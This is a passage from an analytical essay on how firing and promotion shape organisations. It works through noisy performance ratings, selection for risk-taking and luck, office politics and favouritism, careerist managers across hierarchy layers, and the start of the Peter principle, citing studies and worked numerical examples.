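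| Yudkowsky's condition | Does it hold for the salespeople? |
|---|---|
| The entities replicate | Only in so far as others learn from them, since the firm hires strangers |
| They vary substantially | Yes, though firing narrows the differences |
| They vary substantially in reproduction | Weakly under firing, since 900 out of 1,000 simply stay; more under promotion, since a manager can train dozens |
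| Traits and reproduction remain correlated | While the firm keeps its measure and customers keep responding to the same skills |
| Traits pass on accurately over many generations | Perfectly while someone stays, but hardly at all once they leave |
| New members often make up a significant share | Yes, 10% to 25% a year in the examples above |
| All this continues for many generations | No; if a fifth of the staff changes each year, 50 years is about ten generations |

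Organisations have far too few generations by biological standards. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread. DNA can last that long because it copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters. He compares a single round of filtering to the night sky. Long-lived stars are easier to find than stars that exploded young, but new stars do not inherit whatever made the old ones last, so nobody expects stars to contain intricate machinery for prolonging their lives.

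He also measures selection in bits, where one bit halves the field. About 35% of people would survive ten yearly cuts of 10% by luck, so a salesperson who survives them has been through roughly 1.5 bits of selection. A good sales method may take hundreds of bits to describe, so firing can supply very little of it and nearly all must come from someone who thought it up.

Practices might satisfy the conditions better than people do. A sales script can spread to the whole firm in a month and stay word for word the same. One of Yudkowsky's readers similarly objected that companies copy each other's successful ideas without reproducing. Another replied that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control after decades of advocacy by W. Edwards Deming and others, and the first reader weakened "likely" to "conceivably". Copying is fast when it happens, but someone has to notice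 that a practice works and choose to adopt it, so the firm relies on its members' judgement as well as on selection.

### What one round can do

Another reader accepted the seven conditions for complex structures but argued that selection can have important results without building any. He imagined self-replicating machines with a switch that stops them after a while. If one had a broken switch and passed the fault on, its descendants could overrun everything after a single step of selection.

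The equivalent in the sales firm is a rare trait that already exists among the staff. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 salespeople are willing to lie to customers, and that lying adds one and a half standard deviations to their yearly counts. One round of firing raises their share of the staff only slightly above 2%. But they would make up about a third of the ten highest scorers, so if the firm promotes those ten, about three of its new managers will be liars after a single round of promotion.

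This answers Yudkowsky only on a narrower question. A single round of promotions can put an unusual kind of person in charge, but only if such people already work there and the score strongly favours their trait. If lying raised a person's score by only half a standard deviation, liars would get well under one in ten of the promotions.

### The cost of wanting several things at once

Even when the traits already exist, an organisation that selects for many of them in the same person must test a very large number of candidates. John Wentworth makes this argument in *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*, an essay about finding collaborators for very hard research problems. Half of all people are above the median in mathematics, and if writing skill is unrelated, a quarter are above the median in both. Each such requirement is one bit of selection and doubles the number of people to test, so *k*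 bits require about 2^*k* candidates. Testing everyone on Earth would provide only about 34 bits. Training time, by contrast, grows roughly in proportion to the number of skills, provided that anyone knows how to teach them.

For example, a sales firm might want a manager who is good at selling, judging staff, planning and handling complaints, and in the top tenth at each of these. If the skills were unrelated, one person in 10,000 would qualify. A firm with 200 vacancies a year and five applicants for each would see such a person about once a decade. In practice, skills tend to go together, which makes the search easier, but Wentworth argues that the number of applicants needed still grows exponentially as more skills are required, unless the correlations between them also rise quickly.

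The argument is strongest for jobs one person must do alone. A firm can hire one person who plans well and another who handles complaints well, so it doesn't need every skill in every employee. The firm also selects on a single count, which avoids the exponential search but weakens the effect on each skill. If four unrelated skills contribute equally to the lasting trait, a yearly gain of 0.12σ in the trait improves each skill by only 0.06 of its standard deviation.

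Wentworth offers a more speculative explanation of why organisations seldom train systematically. An organisation needs a test to know whether its training works, and once it has one, it is usually cheaper to use the test to pick people who can already pass. A reader who reviewed the essay suggested selecting for the one quality that is hardest to teach and training the rest. The sales firm could use the count it already keeps to compare recruits who had different trainers, then give more recruits to the trainers whose pupils sell most. Newcomers would then learn more of what works and the ceiling would rise, but only because someone had decided to look for better training.

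## What do noisy performance signals do to selection?

Most of the figures so far assumed an accuracy (*r*) of 0.7, which means that about half the variation in a year's scores is noise, or temporary luck. Noise lowers *r*, and the yearly gain from a firing rule falls in proportion. Noise can also change which people the rule favours, which is harder to notice because the average score may keep rising.

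### How accurate ratings are

Many organisations have no measure like a count of contracts and rely on supervisors' ratings instead. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, found an average correlation of 0.52 between two supervisors' ratings of the same people's overall performance. If each rating is the employee's real level plus an independent error, that correlation is the reliability, and its square root, 0.72, is the accuracy, meaning the correlation between a rating and the real level. A firm that fired people on one supervisor's rating would then get 72% of the gain from perfect ratings.

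The average reliability depends on how much weight each study gets. Zhou, Sackett and colleagues (2024), in *An updated meta-analysis of the interrater reliability of supervisory performance ratings*, pooled 132 samples with a new method that stops large studies from dominating the result. The exact figure has a limited effect on the gain because accuracy is the square root of reliability. Reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.7 give accuracies of 0.63 and 0.84, so the gain changes by less than a fifth either way.

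A more serious problem is that two supervisors can agree and both be wrong about an employee's lasting trait, because they observe the same year of work and a lucky year may impress them both.

Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, studied what goes into a rating. They used two sets of more than 2,000 managers, each rated by seven people, including two bosses, two peers and two subordinates. Having two raters of each kind makes it possible to separate several influences. If both bosses rate a manager higher than both subordinates do, the difference probably comes from their position in the organisation, but if one boss is more generous than the other on every question, it probably comes from that boss. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* attributes a little over 27% of the variation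 in supervisors' ratings to general performance and over 49% to effects related to the rater. On those figures, a single rating depends more on who gave it than on how well the employee works, and its accuracy is just over a half.

Some of the disagreement between raters may be informative. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* argues that bosses, peers and subordinates may hold different but equally valid views of someone's performance. A subordinate knows whether a manager explains things clearly, but the manager's boss may never find out. A firm that promotes on bosses' ratings alone would then select for the part of the job that bosses can see.

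### Waiting for more evidence

An organisation can reduce noise by averaging several years. If one year's score has reliability *R* and luck is independent from year to year, averaging *n* years leaves the lasting part unchanged and divides the variance of the luck by *n*. The reliability of the average is then *R* / (*R* + (1 − *R*)/*n*), which simplifies to:

reliability of the average = *nR* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*R*)

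The table shows results for a score with a reliability of 0.3. The last column assumes normal distributions and a firm that fires the lowest-scoring 10% of 1,000 people.

| Years averaged | Reliability | Accuracy | People fired who are better than average, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 1 |

Waiting for several years of scores makes firing decisions more accurate and much fairer to individuals, but it can raise the organisation's average less because selection happens less often. Firing the lowest 10% every year on single-year scores raises the average by about 0.1σ in the first year and about 0.4σ by the fifth, if the spread stays constant and nobody else leaves. Waiting five years and then firing the lowest 10% raises it by only 0.14σ. Even if the firm fired 500 people at that point, to match total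 dismissals under the yearly rule, the gain would be 0.33σ, with no improvement in the meantime.

A compromise is to decide whom to fire each year using a rolling five-year average of performance. This works for veterans, but recruits don't have five years of results, so the firm must either exempt them or judge them on less evidence.

The formula also assumes that each year's error is independent of the last. But a supervisor who overrates someone this year will probably do so again next year, and Viswesvaran and colleagues found that ratings by the same person are always more consistent than ratings by different people. If we take the 27% and 49% above and treat the remaining 24% as luck that changes every year, five ratings from one supervisor raise the accuracy only from 0.52 to 0.58, while five ratings from different supervisors raise it to about 0.81. Moving people between supervisors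 can therefore improve accuracy more than adding years of records from the same one. These rating errors are random across the firm, unlike favouritism, which pushes promotions in a consistent direction.

### Selection for variability

Consider a sales force in which everyone has the same lasting ability, so selection cannot raise average performance. Half the staff are steady people who sign many small orders, and half are volatile people who chase a few large ones. Both groups' yearly scores average zero, but the standard deviation is 1 for the steady group and 2 for the volatile group. If promotion requires a score of 2, then in a given year 2.3% of the steady group and 15.9% of the volatile group qualify, so the volatile group gets about seven times as many promotions.

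*Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* gives the general form of this result. When a system picks the highest scorer among candidates with the same average score, a candidate's chance of being picked rises with the variance of their score. In the example, the promoted people then disappoint, averaging zero the following year, the same as everyone else.

Firing has the opposite effect. If the firm fires the lowest 10%, the cut-off is about −1.9, and the rule removes 17% of the volatile group but only 3% of the steady group. If recruits come equally from both groups and another 10% of staff leave each year for unrelated reasons, the volatile group shrinks to about a third of the workforce. If the firm promoted only the top 1%, the volatile group would still win nearly all the promotions. Together, the two rules would produce a mostly cautious workforce managed by risk-takers, although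 nobody designed either rule to select for risk.

Variability can come from workload as well as temperament. An average based on few cases varies more than one based on many, so people with few cases are overrepresented at both the top and the bottom of a ranking. If two salespeople each have an even chance of closing any deal, one who pitches to ten customers a year will close at least seven deals in about one year in six, while one who pitches to 100 will almost never close at least 70. A firm that ranks its staff by success rate will therefore partly select for small workloads.

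Whether this harms the intended goal depends on the work. A laboratory looking for one important discovery may want people who usually fail but occasionally have a major success. In a sales firm, large deals may just replace dependable business.

Firing can also remove people who are still learning. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) describes an earlier simulation in which firms used one of two technologies. One gave a fixed return, while the other started badly but improved with practice and was eventually better. Firms using the second technology tended to fail before they had practised enough to benefit, so its share declined. A salesperson who spends the first year building relationships runs a similar risk under a rule that counts only that year's contracts.

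### When people choose to gamble

So far each person's level of risk has been fixed. People can also take more risk to get promoted. This incentive effect makes selection less accurate because the extra risk adds noise to the scores.

*Risk Taking in Selection Contests* (Hvide and Kristiansen, 2000) studies contests in which people choose how much risk to take rather than how hard to work. A weaker contestant can improve their chances by gambling. For example, if two people's scores both have a standard deviation of 1 and one person scores a point higher on average, the better one wins 76% of the time. If the weaker one switches to a riskier approach that raises their standard deviation to 3, the better one wins only 62% of the time.

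With two contestants, the abler one has no reason to copy this risk-taking. With 50, someone is likely to post an extreme score, so even an able and careful person may need to gamble to come first. Hvide and Kristiansen show that a contest may select better when it has fewer contestants, and also when the organisation restricts their quality, because people who expect strong rivals have more reason to take risks. Fang and Noe (2018), in *Less competition, more meritocracy?*, similarly conclude that stiffer competition for promotions and grades makes contestants take more risks, which weakens the link between ability and selection. If the amount of luck stays the same, the candidate chosen from 50 is well above the one chosen from five, but that advantage can shrink or disappear if the larger field makes everyone gamble.

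People also differ in how much they dislike risk. *Contests as Selection Mechanisms* (2017) examines a contest between two players, one abler and one less averse to risk. In theory, if the prize is large enough, the less able player can win at least as often as the abler one. A laboratory experiment confirmed that tolerance for risk can make up for lower ability. A firm that rewards promotion very heavily may therefore choose people partly for their willingness to compete for it.

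### When luck lasts

A salesperson who went to school with the purchasing manager of a large company may benefit from the connection every year. This is luck, but it persists just as skill does, so it is part of the lasting trait as defined here, and averaging cannot remove it.

Denrell and colleagues show that when performance is a noisy signal of skill, selection can reduce skill even as performance improves. They simulate 50 firms, but their formal model also covers individuals. Half of all entrants are skilled, which adds one point to their performance, and luck accounts for the rest. In each period, new entrants replace the lowest-performing 10%. If everyone's luck changes each period, the skilled share keeps rising. If entrants keep their initial luck, the outcome depends on how luck is distributed. The skilled share still rises with a normal distribution, but with a long-tailed one,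 where enormous strokes of luck are rare but not negligible, it rises at first and then falls almost all the way back to a half.

The bar for survival rises as weak performers leave. The share of skilled people above a given bar explains the decline. The figures below use the two distributions from the simulations, a normal distribution and a *t*-distribution with one degree of freedom.

| Performance needed to survive | Skilled share with normal luck | Skilled share with long-tailed luck |
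|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 53% |

When luck is long-tailed, anyone who scores above 10 has had so much luck that one point of skill hardly mattered. If luck changes every period, survivors have to pass a new test each time, and passing the early tests depends a good deal on skill because the threshold is still moderate.

Average performance rises throughout, so an owner who cares only about the count might see no problem. The problem arises when recruits copy the longest-serving stars, whose success may have come largely from circumstances the recruits cannot reproduce.

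Researchers disagree about how often work produces such extreme results. In *The Role of Measurement Characteristics in Observed Departures from Normality*, Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2013) dispute O'Boyle and Aguinis's claim that job performance is highly skewed. They suspect that the measures caused the extreme results, and they argue that a proper test must cover the full range of performers and compare similar jobs. The answer may well differ between measures, because a rating from one to five cannot have the long tail that total sales can.

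Early success can produce extreme results by making later success more likely. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* illustrates this with an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles, with every value between zero and one equally likely. Each draw makes that colour more likely to be drawn again, much as a salesperson's first big client can lead to more sales by bringing referrals.

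Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, argue that the most successful people need not have the highest expected ability when extreme results are a sign of unreliability. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, similarly argue that correctly predicting a big hit can win a manager promotion but be a sign of poor judgement. Someone who routinely makes wild forecasts is more likely to have forecast a rare event that happened.

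*A normative theory of luck*, a later study of academic citations, tested the prediction that the most-cited papers would have lower expected merit, but found the dip in the middle range instead. Its explanation is that early luck can bring a mediocre paper many citations, but lack of merit eventually limits their growth, so the most-cited papers still have the highest merit. If careers work like citations, the people whose records mislead a firm most are those who have done well without reaching the top. Extreme success is therefore not a reliable sign of low ability, and how much it reveals about ability depends on how strongly early luck contributes to later success.

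### The Wisconsin superintendents

The best-known evidence that careers can look random comes from *Almost Random Careers* (March and March, 1977), a study of school superintendents in Wisconsin from 1940 to 1972. A superintendent runs a school district, so these people were near the top of their profession.

*Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* includes March and March's work among models in which careers depend on imperfect samples of performance. Such models can explain why the risk of leaving a job changes with experience, even if everyone is equally able. If each superintendent started with three points of goodwill, gained or lost one each year on a coin toss, and left when none remained, nobody would leave in the first two years and one in eight would leave in the third. The risk would later decline because most of those who remained would, by luck alone, have goodwill to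 spare.

Chance can produce a declining risk of leaving, but so can differences in ability, since the weakest people leave first. The pattern alone therefore doesn't show that chance caused it. Superintendents may also have been better than the teachers they once worked with, even though their careers were nearly random, because earlier promotions may have selected them so well that few differences remained among them.

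Promotion narrows the spread of ability among those selected, just as firing does among those who stay. If a year's score has a reliability of 0.5 among ordinary staff and the firm promotes the top 10%, reliability within the promoted group falls to about 0.37. After a second such promotion it is roughly 0.29. Appointments to the most senior posts may therefore be close to random, even in an organisation whose earlier promotions worked well. Selection can still have determined what kind of person is considered, but it gives little reason to expect that the person chosen is the best candidate.

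### Chief executives and bad luck

Some noise is easy to remove because everyone can see it. An oil company's profits fall when the price of oil falls, whoever runs it. Standard economic theory predicts that boards will allow for this by comparing a chief executive with others in the same industry.

Boards do not seem to fully discount industry and market conditions when they decide whether to fire a chief executive. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, collected 3,365 departures of chief executives from 1993 to 2009 and classed 875 of them as forced. When an industry's performance fell from the 90th percentile to the 10th, the probability that a chief executive was forced out doubled. A poor overall stock market also raised the risk, but by less.

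Ignoring industry conditions makes selection less accurate. Suppose lasting differences between executives account for 30% of the variation in company results, luck specific to each company for 30%, and industry conditions for 40%. If a board scores executives only on its own company's results, the score has an accuracy of 0.55. Subtracting the industry average would raise that to 0.71. A board that applies the same standard every year will also fire too many people in recessions and too few in booms, when a rising market can lift a weak executive's results.

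Earlier studies, using data from the 1970s and 1980s, found that boards did filter out such shocks. Jenter and Kanaan attribute the difference to their larger, more recent data set and better method.

*CEO Turnover in a Competitive Assignment Framework* (2010) offers a more charitable reading of the dismissals, arguing that it can be efficient for turnover to depend on industry performance as well as on how an executive compares with rivals. In a downturn, for example, a company may need someone good at cutting costs when its current executive is good at expansion. The board would then be replacing the executive because of events outside anyone's control, but it would not have mistaken bad luck for incompetence.

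Share price reactions do not show whether boards fire good chief executives for bad luck. In an online appendix, Jenter and Kanaan found no evidence that investors reacted differently to announcements of a chief executive's departure in industry recessions and in booms. If investors thought boards were making this mistake, their reactions should be worse in recessions, but the announcements also reveal other news about a company, which could hide a modest difference. Whether or not boards are making this mistake, a chief executive's survival depends partly on when the job began, so a long tenure is weaker evidence of ability than it appears.

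## What happens when office politics decide promotions?

Unlike luck, office politics tends to help the same people every time, because some people are better at winning over whoever decides promotions. Political skill therefore becomes a second trait that the firm selects for, whether or not anyone wants it to.

### Politics as a second trait

Suppose the sales firm promotes people on a score that mixes their lasting performance with their political skill, meaning their knack for gaining favour with the people who decide:

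promotion score = *a* × performance + *b* × political skill

Suppose also that both traits have the same spread, σ, and that *c* is now the correlation between them (in the earlier formulas it stood for a cut-off score). When the firm picks people with high scores, the average performance of those it picks changes in proportion to:

*a* + *bc*

The term *a* appears because the score rewards performance directly. The term *bc* is a by-product of choosing political people, who may perform better or worse than their colleagues.

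The table shows what happens if politics counts twice as much as performance (*a* = 1, *b* = 2), the firm promotes the top 10%, and luck plays no part. If the firm promoted on performance alone, the promoted group's average performance would be 1.75σ above the overall average.

| Correlation between the traits | Performance of those promoted | Their political skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33σ above average | 1.66σ above average |
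| 0 | 0.78σ above average | 1.57σ above average |
| −0.3 | 0.36σ above average | 1.53σ above average |
| −0.5 | Average | 1.52σ above average |
| −0.6 | 0.22σ below average | 1.52σ above average |

If the traits are unrelated, the firm still promotes better performers than average, but loses more than half the possible gain to politics. Performance falls only when *c* is below −*a*/*b*, which is −0.5 here. Since a correlation cannot be lower than −1, the rule can favour poor performers only if politics counts for more than performance. Luck in the scores would shrink all these effects but not reverse them.

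Promotion can create a negative correlation between sales performance and political skill. A salesperson who is hopeless at politics has to be an outstanding performer to reach the top 10%, while one who is very good at politics can get there with mediocre sales. In the example with unrelated traits, the correlation among those promoted is about −0.6. A correlation that negative may be unlikely among new recruits, because energy and quick wits probably help with both selling and politics.

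This matters if the firm promotes one in ten of that group again. If the weights stay the same, average performance rises from 0.78σ to about 1.2σ. If politics counts four times as much as performance in the second promotion, the average falls to 0.65σ. If only politics counts, it falls almost to zero, so the senior managers are hardly better at selling than the average salesperson, even though selling and politics were unrelated among the original staff.

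### How firms come to reward politics

Economists usually treat office politics as a response to incentives rather than a fixed trait. Their models explain why a firm might give weight to politics and why politics might reduce performance.

Milgrom and Roberts (1988), in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*, start from the fact that managers need information from the employees their decisions affect. An employee who wants a better job can spend time on work or on building a case for promotion. The firm loses the time spent on the case even if the manager sees through it, because the employee could have spent that time working. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that a firm may do better to limit its managers' discretion, or to make the better job less attractive by narrowing the difference in pay. Limiting discretion means ignoring some useful information, and narrowing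 the pay difference weakens the reward for good work.

If some people habitually spend more time than others campaigning for promotion, political skill becomes more negatively correlated with performance. *Dilbert-Peter Model of Organization Effectiveness* (Sobkowicz, 2010) simulated a hierarchy in which employees' efforts to promote themselves reduced their output. When bosses also judged candidates by appearance, and people rose to jobs they could not do well, the organisation's effectiveness declined quickly. The decline came from these effects combined, so the result does not show how much politics alone would reduce effectiveness.

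*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains a different kind of politics, in which subordinates tell the boss what they think she already believes. A boss who cannot check a subordinate's research directly may compare its conclusion with her own opinion. Suppose she expects a new product to sell well and his research suggests that it won't. If she takes agreement as a sign of competence, he has a reason to shade his report towards her view. This can happen even if she doesn't enjoy flattery, as long as she uses her own opinion as evidence. The more his pay depends on her assessment, the harder he works on the research, but the more he also shades the result.

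Favouritism occurs when a boss likes some people more than others. In *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel (1996) argue that firms tolerate some of it because supervisors value authority over their subordinates. Firms can respond with bureaucratic rules that give less weight to a supervisor's judgement. A seniority rule, for instance, leaves little room for favouritism, but it ignores what the supervisor knows about who is good.

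Promotion contests also reward people for making rivals look worse. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) showed that a large pay gap between winners and losers encourages sabotage as well as effort, so it can be sensible to pay people more equally. *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* (Chen, 2003) concluded that the most able contestants attract the most sabotage, so they may not have the best chance of promotion.

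In a small example, three salespeople would normally sign 10, 8 and 8 contracts in a month, and each can make one rival lose 3 contracts by, say, failing to pass on messages. Both of the weaker sellers target the strongest, whose count falls to 4. The strongest can retaliate against only one of them, so the other finishes with the highest count, 8. The firm follows its rule and promotes that person instead of its best seller.

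### When a good subordinate is a threat

A manager who chooses staff may prefer weak ones. *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (Friebel and Raith, 2001) models a firm with an owner, a manager and a worker. The manager recruits and trains the worker. The owner doesn't know how good either of them is, but sees whether their joint project succeeds. A worker who is better than the manager can try to tell the owner so, hoping to take the manager's job.

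A poor manager then has reasons both for and against hiring a good worker. She makes the project more likely to succeed, which protects him, but she may also expose him. Suppose the project succeeds 50% of the time with a good worker and 30% of the time with a weak one, and the owner fires the manager if the project fails or the good worker's message reaches the owner. If 20% of such messages get through, the manager keeps his job 40% of the time with a good worker, compared with 30% with a weak one. If 60% get through, his chance with a good worker falls to 20%, and the weak worker is the safer choice.

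Friebel and Raith therefore defend the chain of command, the rule that employees should speak only to their immediate boss. Restricting communication makes it harder for the owner to discover a bad manager, but it gives bad managers less reason to hire badly. Depending on the costs, the best policy can be complete openness, complete restriction or something in between. They also cite a survey of 305 firms, only 9% of which had subordinates appraise their managers.

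In the model, the manager hires a weak worker on purpose, in response to an incentive. Selection could produce the same pattern. If some managers avoid hiring very capable people because they feel uneasy around them, they will face fewer challengers and may keep their jobs longer. The firm could end up with many such managers, even if none of them ever thought of a subordinate as a threat.

### Jackall's corporate managers

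*Moral Mazes* (Jackall, 1988) gives the best-known account of a workplace where politics decides careers. Jackall, a sociologist, interviewed managers at every level of two industrial firms and a large public relations agency. A former vice-president told him that what is right in a corporation is "what the guy above you wants from you". Jackall wrote that in such firms "interpretations of performance, not necessarily performance itself, decide one's fate".

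Looking back two decades later, Jackall (2009) described senior managers in *Moral Mazes Redux* as people of proven and fairly equal ability, among whom credit and blame seemed arbitrary. If earlier promotions had left few differences in performance among them, as may have happened with the Wisconsin superintendents, political skill could decide who was promoted next.

Weak records made this worse. In Laroche and Jackall (2006), an interview about the book, Jackall claims that large corporations had no system for tracking credit and blame. People who moved up quickly could leave their mistakes to their successors. The textile firm he studied gave one promising young manager three consecutive six-month posts. If the manager had saved money by neglecting the machinery, someone else would probably have been in charge when it broke down.

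When a manager won a struggle for control, he almost always filled the important posts with colleagues who had come up through the same divisions, because he felt comfortable with them. Members of other groups were expendable. This favouritism doesn't necessarily select for political skill, since a poor politician could rise by having started out alongside the eventual winner.

Jackall also describes ambitious managers changing their appearance, vocabulary and expressed opinions to suit current fashion, and eventually changing their habits of mind. In the interview with Laroche, he calls this voluntary and says that some people drop out or settle for a fixed role instead. Incentives and selection therefore both shaped the managers at the top of these firms, and interviews conducted after they got there cannot separate the two effects.

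Jackall's fieldwork shows in detail how managers understood their careers, but it does not measure how much performance counted. People who are passed over have a reason to blame politics, and those who are promoted may not know why. It is also hard to know how typical the firms were. Jackall gathered some material at 36 other corporations that eventually denied him full access, and he did most of his work in the 1980s. He had not done extensive fieldwork in decentralised organisations, but conversations with people in them led him to suspect that personal ties might matter even more there.

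### Why the effect might grow with each layer

Several bloggers have built a bolder argument on Jackall's book. In a firm with a chief executive and one worker who makes widgets, the worker can see whether the widgets work and the chief executive can see whether the firm makes money. A manager between them sees less of these results but can still talk to both people. With three layers of management, the middle layer deals only with other managers.

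Performance there is hard to judge, so managers look for signs of it, such as a project that sounds impressive. The people who care most about advancement put the most effort into producing these signs, and they get promoted. They then decide whom to promote next, and prefer people who resemble them. Later recruits take this culture for granted, and may make claims about their work that neither they nor their bosses expect to be true. In the most pessimistic version, managers come to believe that everyone above a certain level is equally competent, so people can compete only on loyalty and willingness to sacrifice their lives outside work.

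The argument combines two processes that a calculation can separate. Suppose that 10% of a firm's workers are careerists, who care more about rising than about the work. In one firm, only careerist managers favour careerists, giving them three times anyone else's chance of promotion, while other managers ignore the trait. In a second firm, every manager gives careerists twice anyone else's chance, perhaps because careerists are better at looking good. Managers at each level choose who joins that level, and the table shows the share of careerists once it has stopped changing.

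| Promotions above the workers | Only careerist managers favour careerists | All managers favour careerists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 18% |
| 2 | 14% | 31% |
| 3 | 17% | 47% |
| 4 | 22% | 64% |
| 5 | 29% | 78% |

When careerists are rare, their preference for promoting other careerists has little effect, because few decision-makers share it. The effect grows at higher levels, where careerists make more of the decisions. A smaller advantage that every manager gives careerists has a much larger effect, and it compounds with each layer even if managers don't favour people like themselves. A firm that wants to prevent either outcome would therefore do well to look first at what its ordinary, well-meaning managers reward.

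Firms also have fewer layers of management than some versions of the argument implied. One account described 25 levels, but a reader pointed out that a chain that long would need about 33 million employees even if each manager had only two subordinates. The author corrected the claim after another reader noted that the book's figures referred to pay grades. If each manager has seven subordinates, a firm of 10,000 people needs only about five layers.

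### Objections from people who have worked there

Many readers of these essays did not recognise their own workplaces in them. One described his father, a middle manager in a very large corporation, who worked fewer hours than his son did and once turned down a request to move his family, but was later promoted. A manager at a company that had grown from 3,000 people to 10,000 said that most colleagues did reasonable things because politics was too much trouble. In his experience, managers seldom harmed the business to get ahead. More often, they avoided helping it when doing so would have hurt them personally.

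The reader who described his father also objected that most people want to do their job and go home, so there may not be enough extremely ambitious people to fill the ranks of middle management. If 2% of employees are careerists and one employee in seven is a manager, careerists would hold only 14% of management posts even if the firm promoted all of them. But they could still fill the few jobs at the top. The objection is therefore much stronger against claims about middle managers than about senior executives, and the reader did not doubt that senior management could be as bad as described.

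Other replies supported the argument. A former middle manager at Google said coaching his staff made his team more productive but did nothing for his career. The people above him could not tell that he was responsible, and his subordinates' opinions counted for little because they were junior. To advance, he had to spend his time on things senior people would notice. But a software engineer at the same company thought the work that earned promotions there was usually valuable.

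Another reader asked why, if large firms were so dysfunctional, their laptops and medicines kept getting better. Competition between firms may limit how far the process can go, or the improvements may come from small firms that large ones later buy, or from departments that office politics has not reached. None of these replies came with data, and the readers who commented were not a random sample. One of the bloggers conceded that the case was abstract and that it would be fair to ask for empirical work on how common and how large such problems are.

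### A bank and a fruit farm

The best evidence about smaller effects comes from firms' own records. Cullen and Perez-Truglia (*The Old Boys' Club*, 2023) studied a large financial institution that rotated its managers, so employees got new bosses for reasons unrelated to their performance. Men who moved to a male manager rose faster over the following years than they would have under a female one. For women, the manager's sex made no difference. Differences in effort, performance or resignations could not explain the men's advantage, which accounted for about a third of the gap in promotions between men and women.

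Socialising seems to explain the advantage, which appeared only among men who worked physically close to their managers. Those men also took more of their breaks with their managers. To check that the cause was not simply a preference for men, Cullen and Perez-Truglia looked at smokers. When male smokers moved to male managers who also smoked, they took more breaks with their managers, and the bank later promoted them at a higher rate.

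This looks like the case in which politics dilutes selection. The bank gave some promotions to people who happened to share breaks with the boss, and there is no sign that they were worse at their jobs than other candidates. What helps someone rise may also not be a lasting trait, since a smoker loses the advantage when a non-smoker takes over the team.

*Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2009) reports a field experiment on a fruit farm. The managers at first earned a fixed wage, and they favoured workers they had social ties to, regardless of ability. Partway through the season, the researchers introduced a bonus based on the average productivity of the workers each manager supervised. The managers then directed their help towards the ablest workers, whether or not they had ties to them.

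The farm experiment concerns day-to-day help rather than promotion, but it shows a problem with promoting on output. Under the fixed wage, favoured workers picked more fruit, but the favouritism lowered the farm's overall performance. A firm that looked only at each worker's output would have seen the manager's friends doing well and concluded that it was promoting on merit. The favouritism shrank when it began to cost managers money, which shows that it isn't a fixed feature of managers.

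### Growth and connections in China

Chinese provincial leaders provide a much larger test, because the Communist Party can compare them on a measured objective, economic growth, and their careers are on public record. Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political Turnover and Economic Performance*, examined the top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995. Leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Average growth over a leader's tenure mattered more than growth in a single year, as one would expect if the Party were trying to distinguish performance from luck.

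In *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) used biographies of Central Committee members to estimate each person's rank in the Party at its congresses from 1982 to 2002. They found that strong economic growth did not bring a higher rank at any of those congresses, while ties to powerful leaders, education and the collection of provincial revenue did.

Li and Zhou looked at whether provincial leaders kept their jobs or moved up, while Shih and colleagues looked at standing within a national elite that also includes generals and ministers. Growth might help a governor keep his job but do little for his rank in that elite. The role of revenue also complicates any contrast between performance and connections, because collecting taxes is a kind of performance too, though not the kind economists had assumed the Party rewarded.

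Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015) suggest another explanation in *Political Selection in China*. They counted a provincial leader as connected if he had once worked with someone who was now one of the country's top leaders. Good growth figures improved a leader's chances of promotion more if he was connected. A study that averages over all leaders could therefore find a strong effect of growth or almost none, depending on how many of them were connected.

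Here the weight on performance depends on connections, so the Party selects for growth mainly among people its leaders already know. The simple score, *a* × performance + *b* × political skill, cannot represent this because it gives performance the same weight for everybody. Jia and colleagues explain the pattern by the danger that an able subordinate poses to a leader, much as in the model by Friebel and Raith. A leader who trusts a former colleague to remain loyal can safely promote him for being good at the job. Connections also had a stronger effect when the provincial leader was much younger than his patron, which fits this explanation, since a much younger man has more to gain by waiting his turn. None of these studies can fully rule out that patrons also send money to their protégés' provinces. If they do, the growth that seemed to earn a promotion was partly the result of favouritism,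 like the extra fruit picked by the managers' friends.

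## Does selecting the best individuals raise the organisation's total?

Promoting the best sellers can lower a firm's total sales, even if the firm measures sales accurately and keeps politics out of its promotions. Their past sales may be a poor predictor of how well they do in the new job, or they may have sold more partly by hurting their colleagues' results.

### The Peter principle

The first of these problems is the Peter principle, which Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull named in a satirical 1969 book: in a hierarchy "every employee tends to rise to his level of incompetence". People get promoted out of jobs they do well and stay in jobs they do badly, so in time many posts belong to someone who is bad at them. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) counts a firm as following the principle if it gives current performance more weight in promotions than it would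 if it only wanted the best managers.

Benson and colleagues tested this with records from a company that sells software for calculating sales staff's pay. The records cover 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011, of whom 1,553 became managers. They measured how much each manager improved subordinates' sales. Comparing teams' sales would overrate managers who inherited good teams, so they used workers who served under more than one manager. If someone sells 10% more than usual under one manager, after allowing for experience and for conditions at the firm that month, they credit the manager with the difference. The average over all such workers is the manager's value added.

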